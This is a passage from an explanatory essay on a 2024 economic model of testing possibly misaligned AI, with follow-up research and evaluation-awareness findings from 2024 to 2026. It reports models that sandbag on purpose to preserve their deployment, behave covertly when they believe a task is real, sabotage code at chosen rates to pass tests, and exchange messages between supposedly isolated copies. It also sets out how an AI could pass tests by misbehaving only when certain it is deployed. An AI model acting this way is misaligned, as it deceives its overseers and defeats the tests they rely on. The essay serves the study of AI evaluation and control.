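The 2024 model also ends after one AI is tested. In practice, a developer whose system fails will retrain it or build another, and the next one may have similar aims. Chen and colleagues note that a misaligned AI may restrain itself less if it expects such a successor, and leave the question to later work. Suppose failure in the model is worth 1 to the AI instead of 0, because a successor may get what it wanted. With R = 3, the highest rate of good behaviour the AI will accept then drops from 75% to 50%. The principal catches it more easily, but she gets less from it if it passes, and she still has to test the successor.

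Their last reservation is ethical. They cite researchers who see a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon have welfare that matters morally. If so, running such a system repeatedly with altered memories might be wrong, even if the test worked well.

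## Responses and evidence since the paper, 2024 to 2026

In December 2024, soon after the working paper appeared, the economist Tyler Cowen reprinted its abstract in a Marginal Revolution post, *A new paper on the economics of AI alignment*. He wrote that he was "very glad" to see optimal contracts between principal and agent enter discussions of AI alignment, and added that the idea tends to make successful alignment more likely. His two-sentence comment does not discuss whether any real AI meets the model's conditions, a question later work has had to address.

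The 2024 paper still seems to be a working paper. Chen and colleagues issued it as number 30 in the Global Priorities Institute's 2024 series, and Petersen listed it the same way on his homepage in November 2025. In June 2026, his profile on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, listed a journal for another of his papers but none for this one.

### The coding assistant, continued

The three authors next joined Vojtěch Kovařík, a computer scientist in Prague, and Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University to write the August 2025 paper that includes the coding assistant example. They published it in the position paper track at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

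They argue that developers will no longer be able to learn from tests how an AI behaves in deployment unless the tests account for an AI that understands its circumstances and reasons strategically. They also argue that game theory can help, mainly by exposing weak steps in a safety case, which is a developer's structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm.

Kovařík and colleagues draw some of their evidence for the first claim from an experiment on self-copying digital organisms. Researchers tried to hold down the organisms' rate of replication by checking it at particular times. Selection favoured organisms that slowed down during the checks, so they evolved to replicate quickly at all other times, though none of them had reasoned about the checks. Kovařík and colleagues therefore apply their argument to any AI that behaves as if it were strategic, whatever goes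 on inside it. This widens the scope of the 2024 paper, though AI systems would evolve such behaviour only if a developer kept producing new systems and selecting them with the same tests.

The coding assistant illustrates the second claim. The company initially puts the chance that the assistant is misaligned at 50%. If a misaligned assistant sabotages tasks out of fixed habit, a clean record over 1,000 tests almost rules out misalignment. If it instead chooses its rate of sabotage and so passes 37% of the time, a clean record lowers the probability of misalignment only to 27%. The company should then expect an assistant that has passed to plant 2.7 vulnerabilities on average, about 600 times as many as if sabotage were a fixed habit.

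The tests are still worth running because a misaligned assistant would otherwise sabotage all 10,000 tasks. Disguised tests catch 63% of misaligned assistants and limit the rest to about ten vulnerabilities each, so most of the benefit comes from deterring sabotage.

Rejecting the assistant after a single flaw assumes that an aligned assistant never makes one, but Kovařík and colleagues point out that it sometimes will. If an aligned assistant makes an honest mistake in one task out of a thousand, its chance of a clean record is 37%, the same as a misaligned assistant's, so the company learns nothing from a clean record about which type it has.

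A small incentive is enough to make a misaligned assistant choose harm that the graders cannot see. With 1,000 tests, it will choose such harm in every task once doing so is worth more to it than about a thousandth of the value it places on an open vulnerability. Kovařík and colleagues warn against trusting a model's results beyond its assumptions. They describe their own models as basic illustrations and want measurements of current systems to guide better models.

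### Objections from both sides

Some people would not work on this subject until there is firmer evidence of scheming, where an AI secretly pursues aims its developers do not share. Kovařík and colleagues reply that developers might not notice successful scheming immediately, or at all, and that remedies take time to develop.

Others expect the problem to be easy because they believe that companies will always be able to make tests look real, or that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, will reveal any scheming. Kovařík and colleagues regard both beliefs as speculation about future methods. They argue that an AI that knows about interpretability tools may try to fool them too, but grant that this could be harder than fooling an ordinary benchmark.

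A more worrying objection is that testing will fail against a superintelligent AI, and that research on it therefore creates a false sense of safety. Kovařík and colleagues accept that a more capable AI might find more evidence of whether it is being tested, but they find the case for eventual failure far from conclusive. Better AI will help developers build convincing simulations and will also help the tested system detect them. They propose studying which of these abilities improves faster. The 2024 model cannot be used to answer that question, because it takes as given how convincing the simulations are.

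### Protection without disguise

In a paper dated September 2025, Fudenberg and Liang call their approach complementary to the 2024 paper. They limit a misaligned AI's influence by choosing what information it gets, rather than trying to detect such an AI.

In their example, a designer must decide which patients to give a risky treatment. She gains 1 for treating a patient who needs it, loses 1 for treating one who does not, and gets 0 for leaving a patient untreated. She knows from past data that 40% of patients need the treatment. She gives the AI an attribute that splits patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how the attribute relates to need.

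At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI reports this, which is worth 0.4 per patient. At worst, the same patients need treatment, but a misaligned AI reports that two thirds of the larger group need it and nobody in the smaller group does. The designer cannot detect the lie, because two thirds of 60% is 40%, which matches her data. She treats the whole larger group, where nobody needs treatment, and loses 0.6 per patient.

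A rarer attribute limits the damage a misaligned AI can do. Suppose that 25% of patients need treatment and the attribute applies to only 1% of all patients. The AI cannot persuade the designer to treat the other 99%, since at most 25 in 99 of them could need it, so it can cause at most 1% of patients to be treated wrongly. But an aligned AI can also help her with at most 1% of patients.

This protection would work even on an AI that had a full memory and knew exactly what was going on. However, it does not reveal the AI's type, and it applies to an AI whose advice the designer can compare with old data, whereas the principal in the 2024 model has to let the AI act by itself.

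### Forgetting that others can verify

In the 2024 paper, the principal imposes forgetting on the AI. *Conditional Recall*, by Christoph Schlegel and Xinyuan Sun (October 2025), considers agents that would choose to forget if others could be sure they had forgotten. For example, a seller can safely let a buyer inspect a secret before paying if the buyer is certain to forget it unless he pays. However, a program might keep a hidden copy.

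Schlegel and Sun suggest trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a computer's hardware. Other software on the machine cannot read or alter what happens inside, and the hardware can issue cryptographic proof of which program is running. On recent Nvidia chips, the protection reduces performance by less than 7%. But researchers have shown that an attacker can still extract secrets by observing, for example, timing and patterns of memory access.

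A principal might use such hardware to show a regulator that she had reset an AI between tests, or that she had run as many tests as she promised. The hardware would not remove clues from the tasks, and the AI would have little reason to trust a proof that reached it through an environment the principal controls.

### More scenarios, and an AI that settles for less

In February 2026, Tewolde and colleagues cited the 2024 paper for the screening and disciplining effects it describes, and used its set-up to create problems for comparing algorithms. They solved these abstract problems by computer and did not test any AI models.

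They also add several kinds of test and several rounds of deployment. For example, a developer might test a self-driving car in the city, on the highway and off-road. A misaligned system may then behave perfectly in one setting because it is waiting to misbehave in another, so a good record in the city may be weak evidence of how it will behave on the highway.

Their simplest example also shows how an imperfect reasoner could depart from the 2024 predictions. The principal runs a first test with probability 4/5, and if the agent passes, she runs a second with the same probability. She then deploys it. In deployment the agent gets 10 from the bad action and 1 from the good one. If it takes the good action with probability p, its expected payoff is

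(0.2 + 0.16p + 0.64p²)(10 − 9p).

The AI's best choice is p = 0.55, which gives a payoff of about 2.43. Always taking the bad action (p = 0) gives 2, and raising p slightly from there lowers the payoff. An AI that learned by small adjustments could therefore get stuck at p = 0. The principal would catch it 80% of the time, compared with 52% for an AI that had found p = 0.55.

### How often models recognise tests

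Researchers have measured how well existing models can tell tests from real use. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a 2026 review on the forum LessWrong, collects many of the figures, including results from a benchmark in *LLMs Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. The benchmark asked models whether each of 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of an AI carrying out a task with software tools, because folder names and system settings gave extra clues.

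A score of 0.83 corresponds very roughly to being right three times in four. If an AI read its situation that well in both tests and deployment, and R = 1, the 2024 paper's formula for unreliable marks implies that a principal would need about thirty tests, instead of eight, to let through only one misaligned AI in 700. That increase looks manageable, but an average score reveals little about the rare moments when an AI can be certain that a task is real. An AI that misbehaves only in those moments can pass any number of tests. A June 2026 post listed on Kovařík's LessWrong page (VojtaKovarik) makes a similar point in its title, *Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness*.

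Asking a model to classify transcripts also prompts it to consider whether they come from tests. Other studies count how often a model mentions that possibility unprompted. According to the review, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned it 10% to 15% of the time in audits of its behaviour, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. On one set of honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, the rate rose from 20% to 80% during the later stages of training. Anthropic found that these honeypots closely resembled ones it had used in training.

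A principal who wants to run more tests to compensate for the ones the AI recognises needs a rough idea of how many it recognises. She may not be able to get this from the model's written reasoning.

For that reason, some researchers use linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* found that probes could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and that they classified current deception tests as test-like. The review reports that Anthropic found signs of test awareness in 7.6% of the turns in its audits of Claude Mythos, and that in most of those turns the model did not mention a test in its writing. However, a probe may detect a feature that accompanies recognition of a test but does not affect the model's decisions.

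Models' recognition of tests has already undermined at least one assessment. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. According to the review, Apollo saw so much awareness of testing that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

In their September 2025 study of training against scheming, Apollo Research and OpenAI examined whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Hobbhahn of Apollo reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that covert behaviour increased when the researchers removed a model's remarks that it might be in a test from its reasoning. Belief in a test therefore seems to have caused some of the good behaviour, as one would expect from the 2024 paper. Hobbhahn adds that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini mentioned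 tests more often after this training, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from better recognition of tests.

Another experiment, *StealthEval*, found the opposite effect. It uses a probe to score how much a prompt looks like a test, has a language model rewrite the prompt to resemble an ordinary request, and compares the answers. According to the review, deception fell by about 25% on average with the rewritten prompts, and honesty rose by about 13%. A misaligned type in the 2024 model would have behaved worse once the request looked real. The tested models may have treated the artificial prompts as role-play, in which case hidden aims did not cause the change.

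Meta's Muse Spark came closer to the AI that Chen and colleagues imagine. In Apollo's tests, it named Apollo and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots". According to the review, the model also acted covertly and deliberately underperformed to preserve its deployment.

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a 2026 survey, lists three kinds of remedy: making tests more like deployment, keeping information about tests out of training, and suppressing the AI's awareness of being tested. The 2024 model requires the first. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's researchers offer a way to check it, using the rate of misbehaviour in simulated use as a forecast and comparing it with the real rate after release. They found that these simulations generally outperformed traditional tests. However, such a forecast works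 best for common faults and could miss an AI that is waiting for a rare opportunity.

To test screening and disciplining directly, researchers would have to do more than measure recognition: they would have to give an AI a known preference for the bad action, make it believe that its test results would decide its deployment, and vary the number of tests. The 2024 model predicts that the AI will take the good action more often as the number of tests grows.

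### Two events of July 2026

METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that supposedly isolated copies of an AI had exchanged messages during a test in July 2026, so resetting each copy may not be enough to make it forget. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had reached real organisations, whereas the 2024 model assumes that an AI's actions in a test have no consequences outside it.
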